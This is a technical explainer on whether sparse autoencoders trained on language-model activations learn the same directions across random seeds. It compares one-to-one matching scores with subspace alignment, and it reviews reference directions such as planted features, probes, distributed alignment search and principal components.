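# Subspace alignment as a test of whether sparse autoencoders recover the same directions across runs

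## Sparse autoencoders and the question of whether two runs agree

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. Two training runs on the same data often produce different lists, even when only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, has changed. Subspace alignment measures the difference by comparing the regions of activation space that two groups of directions span, regardless of which individual directions each group contains.

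### Why researchers look for directions

As a language model reads, each of its layers holds one vector, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). In GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that many sparse autoencoder (SAE) studies use, that vector has 768 numbers. Most of these numbers, or neurons, don't have a meaning of their own. Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that single neurons tend to fire in unrelated contexts. One popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts then can't have a neuron each, so they lie along directions that involve many neurons at once.

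The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space, where a feature is a property that the studied model represents. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on both sides. In a model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, a linear classifier could identify black and white stones from the activations with only 62–75% accuracy, but it could identify "my" stones and "your" stones with 99% accuracy. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it steered the model's output towards the bridge. But some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. So the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, looks false, while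 the weak version, that some are, is hard to refute.

"Linear" also covers three claims, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates: a simple classifier can identify a concept from the activations, adding a direction can steer the output, and activations are additive mixtures of such directions. SAEs depend on the third claim.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

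SAEs descend from decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out, and the machinery is simple. Write h for an activation vector. An encoder E turns it into a long list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder D turns the list back into an approximation ĥ:

z = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

Here b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, the basic learned unit of an SAE. A latent's row of encoder weights determines when it fires and how strongly. It adds its column of D, called its decoder direction, to the reconstruction in proportion to how strongly it fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the encoder weights as a gate and the decoder weights as the content written into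 the activation, so it compares latents by their decoder directions. This comparison does not detect when two latents add the same direction but fire on different inputs.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · (sum of the entries of z)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which penalizes latent activity with a weight of α. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) explain in *Aligned Training* that halving a latent's encoder weights and offset while doubling its decoder column halves that latent's penalty without changing the reconstruction. Most recipes prevent this by fixing every decoder column at length one. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest coefficients on each input, setting the rest to zero.

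L0 is the average number of latents active on an input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. In a TopK SAE, L0 is k. In an SAE trained with a sparsity penalty, L0 depends on training and can vary a lot. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, applied one penalty to several image-model settings and got anywhere from 76 active latents out of 3,072 to 552 out of 6,144.

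The other number is explained variance, the share of the activations' variation around their mean h̄ that the reconstruction reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The two trade off against each other. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) raised k from 32 to 80 on GPT-2, and explained variance rose from 0.862 to 0.902.

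Explained variance can be misleading when one direction dominates the activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, where a single direction carries about 99.9% of the variance. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

### More directions than dimensions, in no particular order

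Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents for a 768-dimensional space, or about 21 directions per dimension. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions is overcomplete. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the dictionary must be overcomplete, because 768 mutually perpendicular directions would be too few to represent all the concepts.

But overcompleteness brings ambiguity. At most 768 directions in that space can be linearly independent, so the same activation can be written as infinitely many different combinations of the 16,384 dictionary directions. Sparsity is supposed to single out one combination, but whether it does is disputed. *PhysSAE* (2026) argues that infinitely many overcomplete dictionaries can meet the same reconstruction and sparsity goals. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues for uniqueness, citing a theorem from dictionary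 learning. The theorem says that the dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its entries, if every activation is an exact sum of at most k dictionary directions, no two different k-sparse combinations give the same activation, and the data cover enough combinations. These conditions are demanding, and an SAE that leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained does not meet the first one.

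Even if there were a unique best dictionary, training might not find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the shape of the loss, which has many local optima where training can stop.

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this by imagining that the latents of a trained SAE are shuffled, with each encoder row moved together with its decoder column. The shuffled SAE computes the same function and contains the same directions, although its weight matrices may look very different. Latent 512 in one run therefore has no special relation to latent 512 in another, so any comparison between runs has to use the directions themselves.

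### Cosine, span and projection

Comparing directions takes a little geometry, and a sheet of paper on a table is enough to picture it. Draw arrows of length one from the middle of the sheet. The cosine similarity of two arrows u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The span of a set of arrows is every point that one can reach by stretching, shrinking or reversing them and adding the results. A span is always a subspace: a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat region through the origin.

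Suppose one run learns two directions in a plane, east and north, and a second run learns northeast and northwest. The closest directions across the two runs are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.71, yet each run's directions span the whole plane. The mismatch can be larger in higher dimensions. In 16 dimensions, two sets of 16 mutually perpendicular directions can span the same space even though no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.25 with any direction in the other.

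Projection covers the cases in between. The projection of an arrow onto a subspace is the nearest point to its tip that lies inside, like a shadow cast straight down. If v₁, …, vᵣ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, the projection of x is

P x = (v₁ · x) v₁ + … + (vᵣ · x) vᵣ

If an arrow of length one rises from the sheet at 30 degrees, its projection onto the sheet is about 0.87 long. The square of that length is 0.75, so three quarters of the arrow's squared length lies in the sheet.

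Comparing spans ignores the fact that an SAE's coefficients are never negative. The east and north latents can build only the northeast quarter of the sheet, while northeast and northwest latents build the quarter centered on north. Two dictionaries with identical spans can therefore differ in what they can express.

### When a latent fails to reappear

A latent found in one SAE often has no match in another trained with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose found that two runs on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents. Gerasimov and colleagues distinguish two explanations. The second run may have missed the direction, or it may have covered the same subspace with a different set of directions, just as northeast and northwest span the same plane as east and north.

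If a direction found in one run is absent from the other, any single run misses some directions, and a larger dictionary or several runs might help. If the other run covers the same region but divides it into different latents, neither run missed it, but the researcher's label for the original latent describes a division that training made partly by chance. One-to-one matching, which pairs each latent with a counterpart in the other run and checks their cosine similarity, gives a low score in both cases. Subspace alignment is meant to distinguish them.

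A linear autoencoder is a simpler network that gives a clean example of the second kind. It has no sparsity and no nonlinearity, so good reconstruction determines the subspace it keeps but not the axes within it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) compares pairs of such runs. With 4,096 or more samples, the runs agreed reliably on the projection P, except in two pairs whose training diverged. On measures that depend on the choice of axes, runs trained with plain gradient descent did not agree reliably at any sample size. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, brought agreement on these measures as the data grew.

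The sparsity term determines which axes an SAE chooses, but sometimes it doesn't favor one choice over another, as with Delisle and Tan's dominant direction. TopK limits how many latents fire but doesn't penalize how strongly they fire, so a TopK SAE can reconstruct the direction equally well with one latent that points along it or with several that point partly along it and whose sideways components cancel. In the ten language models they studied, each SAE had between 38 and 106 of these partly aligned latents, and at most 2.6% of them had a counterpart in another run, even though every run captured the direction almost perfectly.

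A dictionary of 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space will normally span the whole space. Comparing the spans of two such dictionaries would therefore give a perfect score even if they had no directions in common. The comparison is informative only for a chosen subset of latents, or for the few dimensions in which a subset is concentrated.

### Agreement between runs and recovery of the truth

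Agreement between two runs does not show that they have found the features the model really uses. Cross-run agreement is the similarity between two learned dictionaries, while recovery is the similarity between a learned dictionary and the true features.

Two runs can agree on features that are wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes SAEs trained on toy data built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. SAEs with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly, but with an L0 of 5, their latents blended features that tended to occur together. These correlations are in the data regardless of the seed, so there is no reason to expect different seeds to expose the error. Runs can also disagree when both have recovered every true feature, because two oversized dictionaries may differ in all their surplus latents.

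An SAE can reconstruct its input well while recovering few of the true features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 runs on synthetic data with 256 planted features each. Reconstruction error was tiny in every run, but together the runs recovered only 215 of a possible 51,200 features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that also uses planted features, the type of SAE that reconstructed best was not the type that scored best on the quality measures.

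Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can measure only whether runs agree, not whether they recover those features. Song and colleagues argue that agreement is a decent stand-in for recovery. They planted 16 features in an 8-dimensional space, with 3 active at a time, and found that agreement between runs and recovery of the planted features rose together during training and ended at similar values. TopK SAEs reached 0.97 on recovery, against 0.63 for SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty. The result is encouraging, but they set both the dictionary size and k to their true values, which are unknown for a real model.

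### Several measures called alignment

Papers use "alignment" and related terms for different measures. Paulo and Belrose, like an earlier blog post from their research group EleutherAI, use "overall alignment score" for the average cosine after the best one-to-one pairing of latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a "mean max cosine", a "fraction paired" and a stricter count of "shared features", all computed from individual pairs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) calls a learned unit "aligned" when its best cosine with a true feature passes a threshold, so it measures recovery. Unlike these measures, subspace alignment compares spans, and it ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. It has no single standard formula.

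Brzozowski and Chung's "alignment score" is the most likely source of confusion, because it is computed within a single run. It is the inner product of a latent's encoder weights with the same latent's decoder direction, and their training method forces it to equal one for every latent. They report that the score correlates with how closely a latent matches one in another SAE (r = 0.65), and that their method makes runs more alike. Still, every latent in two dictionaries could have a perfect score without the dictionaries sharing any directions.

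## Choosing the reference directions

Scoring a learned dictionary requires a second set of directions to compare it with. These reference directions can come from another training run, synthetic data with known features, human labels, or the statistics of the activations. The same formula can work for all of them, but the choice of reference determines whether the score measures agreement or recovery.

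### Another training run

A second training run is the easiest reference to get. It needs no labels or theory of what the features are, and it works for any model. But comparing two runs can't distinguish a correct direction from an error that both runs make.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) work through a small example of how this happens in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A model has two true features, one pointing east and one pointing north, and an SAE has two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. One latent is dead, meaning that it never fires, so the other has to represent both features. The live latent points northeast, and the decoder reconstructs both features as (½, ½). The reconstruction is poor, but training can stall there because a small change to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone doesn't improve it.

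In their version the two features never occur together, and any direction between east and north gives the same total error. Two stuck runs might therefore still disagree. Now let a third of the inputs contain east alone, a third north alone and a third both. A latent at angle θ from east then captures

cos²θ + sin²θ + (cos θ + sin θ)² = 2 + sin 2θ

out of a total squared length of 4. The best angle is 45 degrees, whatever the seed, so every run with one live latent should end up pointing northeast. Two such runs have a cosine of 1 with each other and identical spans, so any measure of agreement gives them a perfect score. Yet their shared direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with either true feature.

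### Features planted in synthetic data

Synthetic data can reveal an error that all runs share, because the correct directions are known. Tang and colleagues' synthetic benchmark, the Linear Representation Bench, has 1,000 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. The directions start random, and an optimizer pushes them apart until no two have a cosine above 0.1. Each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, so about ten are active at once. Each active feature has a random strength above a fixed minimum, and the synthetic activation is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength. The default data set has 100,000 such activations.

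Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 latents on these data. They counted a planted feature as recovered if some latent's encoder weights had an absolute cosine above 0.95 with it. TopK SAEs recovered 85% of the features. SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty recovered none, and planted features had an average cosine of 0.205 with their closest latents. The closest of 16,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.15, so these SAEs had learned almost nothing about the planted directions. Recovery by TopK SAEs also depended on k, and Tang and colleagues report full recovery at k = 32 but 87% at k = 128. The test uses encoder weights, so a latent could fail it despite having the correct decoder direction.

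The same paper gives a theoretical reason why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery. Its theorem concerns a simplified loss that counts only the inputs with a single active feature. Leaving out the offsets, this loss is zero if and only if

w = D σ(E w) for every planted direction w

The theorem's condition for zero loss is that the autoencoder must reconstruct each planted feature exactly when it is the only one present. The condition doesn't require any latent to point along w, because several latents can rebuild w together. When there are more latents than features, there can be many solutions. Tang and colleagues show one for four planted directions, where the loss is near zero but the learned directions match none of the four. This example shows that recovery can fail, which the theorem does not state.

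Suppose the true features are east and north in a plane, and an autoencoder has three latents that point northeast, northwest and southeast. Its encoder weights equal its decoder directions, and any number of latents can fire at once. When the input is east, the northeast and southeast latents each fire at 0.71. Their north and south parts cancel, so the output is east. The northeast and northwest latents reconstruct north in the same way, and the autoencoder also reconstructs any mixture of the two features. The loss is zero on every input, yet no latent is closer than 45 degrees to a true feature.

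This solution is less sparse because it uses two latents where one would do. For a feature of length one, its L1 penalty would be 1.41, compared with 1 for a single latent that points in the right direction. A TopK SAE with k = 1 couldn't use this solution, since a single latent can rebuild a feature perfectly only if its decoder direction is the feature's own. But language-model SAEs often have a k of 32 or more, which leaves plenty of room for such combinations. Recovery therefore depends on how well the sparsity constraint prevents them, which can't be determined from reconstruction error.

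How well results on planted features carry over to a real model depends on how realistic the data are. The simplified loss is a good approximation only if features are so rare that they hardly ever coincide. The benchmark's features are too common for that, and at its default settings the paper's error bound is too loose to be informative. The three-latent example needs no approximation, so its conclusion stands. A more serious problem is that the planted features are independent, while real concepts tend to occur together. Co-occurrence is what drew the lone latent to the northeast in the earlier example, so an SAE that does well on independent features may do worse on real ones. Researchers also build synthetic data for narrower questions, such as what happens when L0 is below its true value or when runs share only a low-dimensional block of directions.

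### Directions from labeled examples

In a real model, people can choose some concepts and look for their directions. The simplest reference direction is a class mean, which is the average of the activations for examples that share a label, scaled to length one. Tang and colleagues computed class means in CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one space, for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. No latent in their standard SAEs reached a cosine similarity of 0.95 with any class mean. The best cosine similarity averaged between 0.51 and 0.68, depending on the type of SAE.

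It is hard to know how much of this failure is due to the SAEs. A class mean includes whatever all photos have in common, and an SAE can put that shared part into its offset c. A good latent for "digital clock" might therefore point in a different direction from the mean of the clock photos. Tang and colleagues also tried a training penalty that pulled 30 latents towards 30 of the class means, after which about 24% of the means had a match. However, directions used in training this way are no longer an independent reference.

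Another source is a probe, a linear classifier trained to detect a concept from the activations. Its weights form a direction that is used to read the concept, so this direction is closer to a latent's encoder weights than to its decoder direction. A probe can also succeed by relying on some other property that usually accompanies the concept.

For a well-understood task, one can go further and build a whole dictionary from labels. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, computed such supervised feature dictionaries and designed tests of whether a dictionary's reconstructions are sufficient and necessary for the model's behavior, whether changing a few latents controls that behavior, and whether the descriptions of latents are faithful to their causal role. They applied these tests to SAEs trained on general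 data and on the task alone. In the task-specific SAEs they found occlusion, where one concept hides another, and over-splitting, where one concept breaks up into many latents. Over-splitting is a good reason to compare spans, because the latents may together span a supervised direction even when none of them matches it alone. Comparing spans won't recover a concept that occlusion has left out of the dictionary.

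### Subspaces found by swapping activations

Class means and probes show where a concept is visible, but the model may not use it there. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the part of an activation that has the right effect on the output. It starts from a hypothesis about a variable that the model computes, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The researcher then pairs each input with a second one in which the variable has a different value, and replaces part of the first activation with the corresponding part of the second:

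h_new = h₁ + P (h₂ − h₁)

P is the projection onto a subspace with a chosen number of dimensions. The subspace is random at first. If the hypothesis is right and P isolates the variable, the model should answer as though only that variable had changed. Training adjusts P so that the model does this as often as possible.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared DAS with publicly available SAEs in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. A learned mask helped the SAEs by picking the latents that worked best for each variable. For the position of the correct answer, DAS on the language model Llama 3.1 8B produced the predicted output 77% of the time, averaged over layers. Neurons chosen with the same kind of mask reached 66%, SAE latents 58%, and swapping the whole activation 46%. DAS was the best method overall, and SAE latents were generally no better than neurons. But for the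 carried digit in two-digit addition, no method did better than chance on Gemma 2 2B.

A weak result for SAE latents has at least two possible explanations. The latents may fail to span the subspace that DAS found, or they may span it only together with directions that carry other information, so that swapping the latents changes too much. The benchmark measures effects on outputs and doesn't distinguish these cases, but comparing the subspaces could.

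DAS suits subspace alignment particularly well because it produces a subspace. The swap depends only on P, so rotating the learned directions within the subspace doesn't change it, and matching latents to individual directions would be meaningless. The main limitation is that someone has to guess the variable first. The search also starts from a random point, so it makes sense to check that two searches find the same subspace before using either result as a reference.

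### Human annotations

Labels can also be used without turning them into directions, by comparing the inputs on which a latent fires with the inputs where people marked a concept. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using bird photos labeled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape, and everyday scenes labeled for 80 kinds of object.

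Klotz and colleagues pick up to three latents for each attribute, one at a time, so that each new latent covers images the earlier ones missed. They count the attribute as detected when at least one of these latents fires. The matching score is high if this happens on most images with the attribute and few without it. Larger dictionaries get better matches by chance, so the method subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

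A latent might still match "sports ball" because it responds to tennis courts. The test for this uses 2,933 pairs of generated bird pictures that differ in one attribute and 2,534 pairs of generated scenes that differ in one object. The perturbation score measures whether the matched latents switch on or off as they should when the attribute or object changes. Both scores fell sharply for an untrained SAE. Some existing measures hardly changed, and one gave the untrained SAE a better score than the trained ones.

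To study sparsity, Klotz and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents on CLIP activations and set the number of active latents to 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128. On birds, the matching score was best at 16 and 32 and fell sharply above 32. On scenes, it was stable up to 32 and then dropped. The perturbation score for scenes peaked at 32. For birds, it was highest when few latents were active, but changed unevenly and partly recovered at larger values. Klotz and colleagues recommend 16 to 32. The labels may partly explain that range, since a bird photo has about 32 labeled attributes on average, but scenes have entirely different labels and also did well at 32.

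The labels also limit what the method can detect. One group of latents responded to orange plumage in general and lost points because the annotators had separated orange upperparts from orange underparts. A latent for a concept that nobody labeled can't score. Because the method compares firing patterns, it provides no reference subspace. Two latents that fire on the same images get the same score, even if their decoder directions are perpendicular.

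### Principal components and neurons

Principal components are computed from the activations alone, without a random seed, which makes them an attractive fixed reference. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on.

Individual components can still be unstable. When two of them explain nearly the same variance, many directions in their shared plane explain about as much, and a small change in the data can rotate the pair. Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er (2026) found this problem in linear autoencoders in *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning*. They trained the network to reconstruct its input from its first unit, from its first two, and so on up to the full width, which in theory makes the units line up with the principal components in order.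 The match was nearly perfect for most components but weaker for the late ones, whose variances were small and close together. The span of the top components is more stable, as long as variance drops clearly after the last one included.

However, high-variance directions aren't necessarily meaningful. In Delisle and Tan's Qwen model, the first principal component would be essentially the one dominant direction, and two runs will agree on it even if they share nothing else. Principal components are therefore more useful as a control. If two runs agree only within the top few, the agreement may reflect little more than the fact that both were trained to reconstruct the activations. Neurons are an even simpler fixed basis, and *MIB* shows that a well-chosen subset is hard to outperform. But all the neurons together span the whole space, so only a subset can serve as a reference.

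| Reference | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another run | Do runs agree? | Both runs can make the same error |
| Planted features | Does the SAE recover the true features? | Real features may be less tidy |
| Class means | Does the SAE contain the typical direction of a labeled class? | A mean mixes the concept with everything else the examples share |
| Probes | Does the SAE contain a direction that detects the concept? | The probe may rely on an accompanying property |
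| Supervised dictionaries | Does the SAE do as well as a dictionary built from labels? | They require a well-understood task |
| DAS subspaces | Do the latents span the part of the activation that carries a given variable? | Someone has to guess the variable |
| Human annotations | Do latents fire where people see the concept? | They give no directions, and labels are incomplete |
| Principal components | Do the latents lie where the activations vary most? | High variance need not mean a meaningful feature |
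| Neurons | Do the latents stay within a chosen set of the model's own coordinates? | Someone has to choose the subset, and single neurons often mix concepts |

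## Matching directions one at a time

Most published figures on whether SAE runs agree come from taking each latent in one dictionary and looking for a partner in the other. The two common ways to do this differ in whether several latents may share a partner.

### Best matches and one-to-one matches

Take two SAEs, A and B, with F latents each. Scale every decoder direction to length one, so that the cosine of two directions is simply their dot product, and compute the cosine of every latent in A with every latent in B:

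Cᵢⱼ = aᵢ · bⱼ

For dictionaries of 16,384 latents, C is a table of about 268 million numbers. Best matching takes the largest number in each row, which is the cosine of a latent in A with its nearest neighbor in B. The average of these is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

MMCS(A → B) = (1/F) · Σᵢ maxⱼ Cᵢⱼ

One can also pick a threshold θ, often 0.7, and count how many latents reach it:

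share(A → B) = (1/F) · (number of latents i with maxⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≥ θ)

One-to-one matching gives every latent in A its own partner in B. It looks for the pairing π with the highest average cosine:

maximize (1/F) · Σᵢ Cᵢ,π(i)

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing without trying them all. Its running time grows with the cube of F, which is tolerable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that one comparison of SAEs with 65,536 latents took a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor.

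The two methods can disagree when a dictionary contains near-duplicates. Suppose A has one latent that points east and another that points 20 degrees north of east, while B has one latent 10 degrees north of east and another due north. Both of A's latents are closest to B's 10-degree latent, with a cosine of 0.98, so the MMCS from A to B is 0.98. A one-to-one pairing must match one of A's latents with B's north latent. The better choice is the 20-degree latent, which has a cosine of 0.34 with north, and the average falls to 0.66. The MMCS also depends on which dictionary one starts from. From B to A it is 0.66, because B's north latent has no close match in A.

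One-to-one matching can also go wrong, because it maximizes the total of the cosines rather than the number of good pairs. Suppose a latent in A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.6 with two latents in B, and another latent in A has cosines of 0.65 and 0.1 with the same two. Keeping the 0.9 pair gives a total of 1.0. The other pairing gives 1.25, so the matching selects it, although neither of its pairs reaches 0.7.

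On real SAEs, these cases seem to be rare. Gerasimov and colleagues matched their dictionaries with both methods, and 97.8% of the latents that had a match under either method had one under both. Paulo and Belrose found that the vast majority of latents had the same cosine under both methods. The exceptions were latents whose nearest neighbor was already matched to another latent, as in the example with the near-duplicates. So best matching is usually good enough, and it takes much less compute.

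Latents can also be matched on properties other than their decoder directions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also pairs latents by the images on which they fire and gets the same ranking of methods. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) matches latents between different layers of a model.

### How many latents two runs share

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm twice on each pair of SAEs, once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder weights, and count a latent as shared only if it gets the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7. They trained their SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order,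 and only the seed for the starting weights changed.

By this rule, which the encoder condition makes conservative, the first two runs shared 42% of their latents.

The encoder and decoder pairings tended to succeed or fail together. Where both gave the same partner, the average cosine was 0.72, and where they gave different partners, it was 0.33. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that the two pairings will almost surely coincide given enough data, if the encoder and decoder directions of every run converge to one common set of distinct features. When the pairings differ, either there wasn't enough data or the runs aren't converging to such a set.

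The cosines in Paulo and Belrose's experiment fell into two groups, one high and one low, and the difference showed in what the latents responded to. In a pair with a cosine of 0.97, both latents fired on adverbs of frequency, such as "often". In a pair with a cosine of 0.10, one latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other fired on fragments of words, often in languages other than English.

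A latent can be meaningful even without a partner, as the Supreme Court latent shows. Given only a written explanation of this latent, a language model could tell with 86.5% accuracy which passages made the latent fire, compared with 50% for guessing. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, and latents that appeared in more runs had better explanations on average. Still, many latents that appeared in only one run were easy to interpret.

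The share of common latents fell as dictionaries got larger and as more latents were active at once. It was lowest, at 30%, for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, although that comparison changes the model as well as the width. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies had reported that over 90% of latents were shared between GPT-2 runs, but Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs were smaller and used the L1 penalty.

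These comparisons mean little unless the seeds differ. An earlier study had good results matching latents across layers in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's large collection of SAEs trained on its Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they suspect that the good results depended on this shared seed.

### Reappearance over many runs

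A single pair of runs shows only whether each latent in one run has a partner in the other. If the two runs share 42% of their latents, every latent might have a 42% chance of having a partner in a new run, which would make instability a matter of luck. Or 42% of the latents might always have a partner and the rest never, which would make instability a property of particular latents. Distinguishing these two possibilities requires more runs.

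Paulo and Belrose trained nine sparse autoencoders. If every latent had a 58% chance of missing a partner in each new run, the chance of missing one in all eight other runs would be 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%. About 35% of latents appeared in only one run, so the failures are concentrated in particular latents. The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero. In the first version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose had inferred from the 42% match rate that close to 60% of learned features could depend on the seed. The nine runs suggest that this dependence is a matter of degree, with some latents appearing in a few runs and others in most.

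Gerasimov and colleagues turned this idea into a score for each latent. They pick one run as the anchor and compare it with N other runs. The reappearance rate of latent i is the share of those runs in which it has a direction match, meaning a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least θ with its own:

p̂ᵢ = (1/N) · (number of runs k in which maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ θ)

Here eᵢ is the decoder direction of the anchor's latent i, and eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the decoder direction of latent j in run k. The rule uses best matching, ignores the encoder and sets θ to 0.7. The average of p̂ᵢ over all the anchor's latents equals the average share of latents above the threshold across the N comparisons. The individual rates also show which latents are above it.

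Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 TopK SAEs in their main experiment, so each anchor has 95 other runs to compare with. Each SAE has 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active at a time. The SAEs were trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 with a billion tokens of web text, in the same order for every run. The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller, separate group reappeared in almost none. They call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if at most 0.05.

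In the comparison of SAE types, a TopK SAE with these settings has 52% stable and 10% unstable latents. For the mean to be 0.75, the remaining 38% must have an average rate of about 0.6. The stable and unstable groups are therefore the peaks of the distribution, and more than a third of the latents are spread between them.

Besides the model, the two experiments differ in dictionary size, the part of the layer studied and the amount of training, so we can't conclude from 0.75 and 42% that runs agree better on GPT-2 than on Pythia. The tests differ too, since a latent can pass Gerasimov and colleagues' decoder test and still fail Paulo and Belrose's encoder test.

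Unstable latents fired less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. They also tended to respond to spelling. Among latents with good automatic explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fired on words beginning with "Tor", while a typical stable one fired on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. As a group, the unstable latents are concentrated in a part of activation space that is also recovered in other runs, which makes it useful to compare subspaces as well as individual directions.

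The number of runs limits how precisely one can know a latent's rate. If p is the true rate, the estimate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N)

For p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.05 with 95 comparisons but 0.18 with eight. The cutoff for unstable latents, a rate of at most 0.05, also needs many runs, because with fewer than 20 comparisons only a latent that never reappears can meet it. With few comparisons, never reappearing is weak evidence of a low true rate. A latent with a true rate of 0.3 would still have a 6% chance of being absent from all eight other runs. A latent absent from 95 other runs is unlikely to have a true rate above 0.03.

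An average over the whole dictionary needs far fewer runs, because each comparison already includes thousands of latents. Song and colleagues say that two or three runs are enough for a stable estimate of their average score. The 36 pairs made from nine runs aren't independent measurements, because each run is in eight of them. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* treats the pairs as dependent for this reason. Error bars that ignore the dependence will usually be too narrow.

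### The case for reporting a score

Song and colleagues want researchers to report how well runs agree as routinely as they report reconstruction error and sparsity. They propose a score called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which is the average absolute cosine after the best one-to-one pairing:

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/F) · max over pairings π of Σᵢ |aᵢ · b_π(i)|

The absolute value comes from independent component analysis, an older technique for separating mixed signals, where a component's sign is arbitrary. It doesn't suit most SAEs well, because their coefficients are never negative. Two latents with opposite directions therefore have opposite effects, but the formula gives them a perfect score of 1. Paulo and Belrose keep the sign, as do Gerasimov and colleagues.

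PW-MCC is also an average, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of latents have a match. Every pair could have a cosine of 0.8, or some could have 1 and others close to 0. Unrelated dictionaries also score above zero. Two random dictionaries of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions would have an MMCS of about 0.14. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends comparing every score with its value for random dictionaries. In its experiments with little training compute, reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions was still within 1.5% of that random level. A count of latents with a cosine above 0.7 hardly needs this correction, because random directions in 768 dimensions almost never have a cosine that high.

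Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens from layer 8 of Pythia 160M and got a PW-MCC of about 0.80. For each type of SAE, they tried a range of settings and kept the one with the highest score over three runs, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable score than to a typical one.

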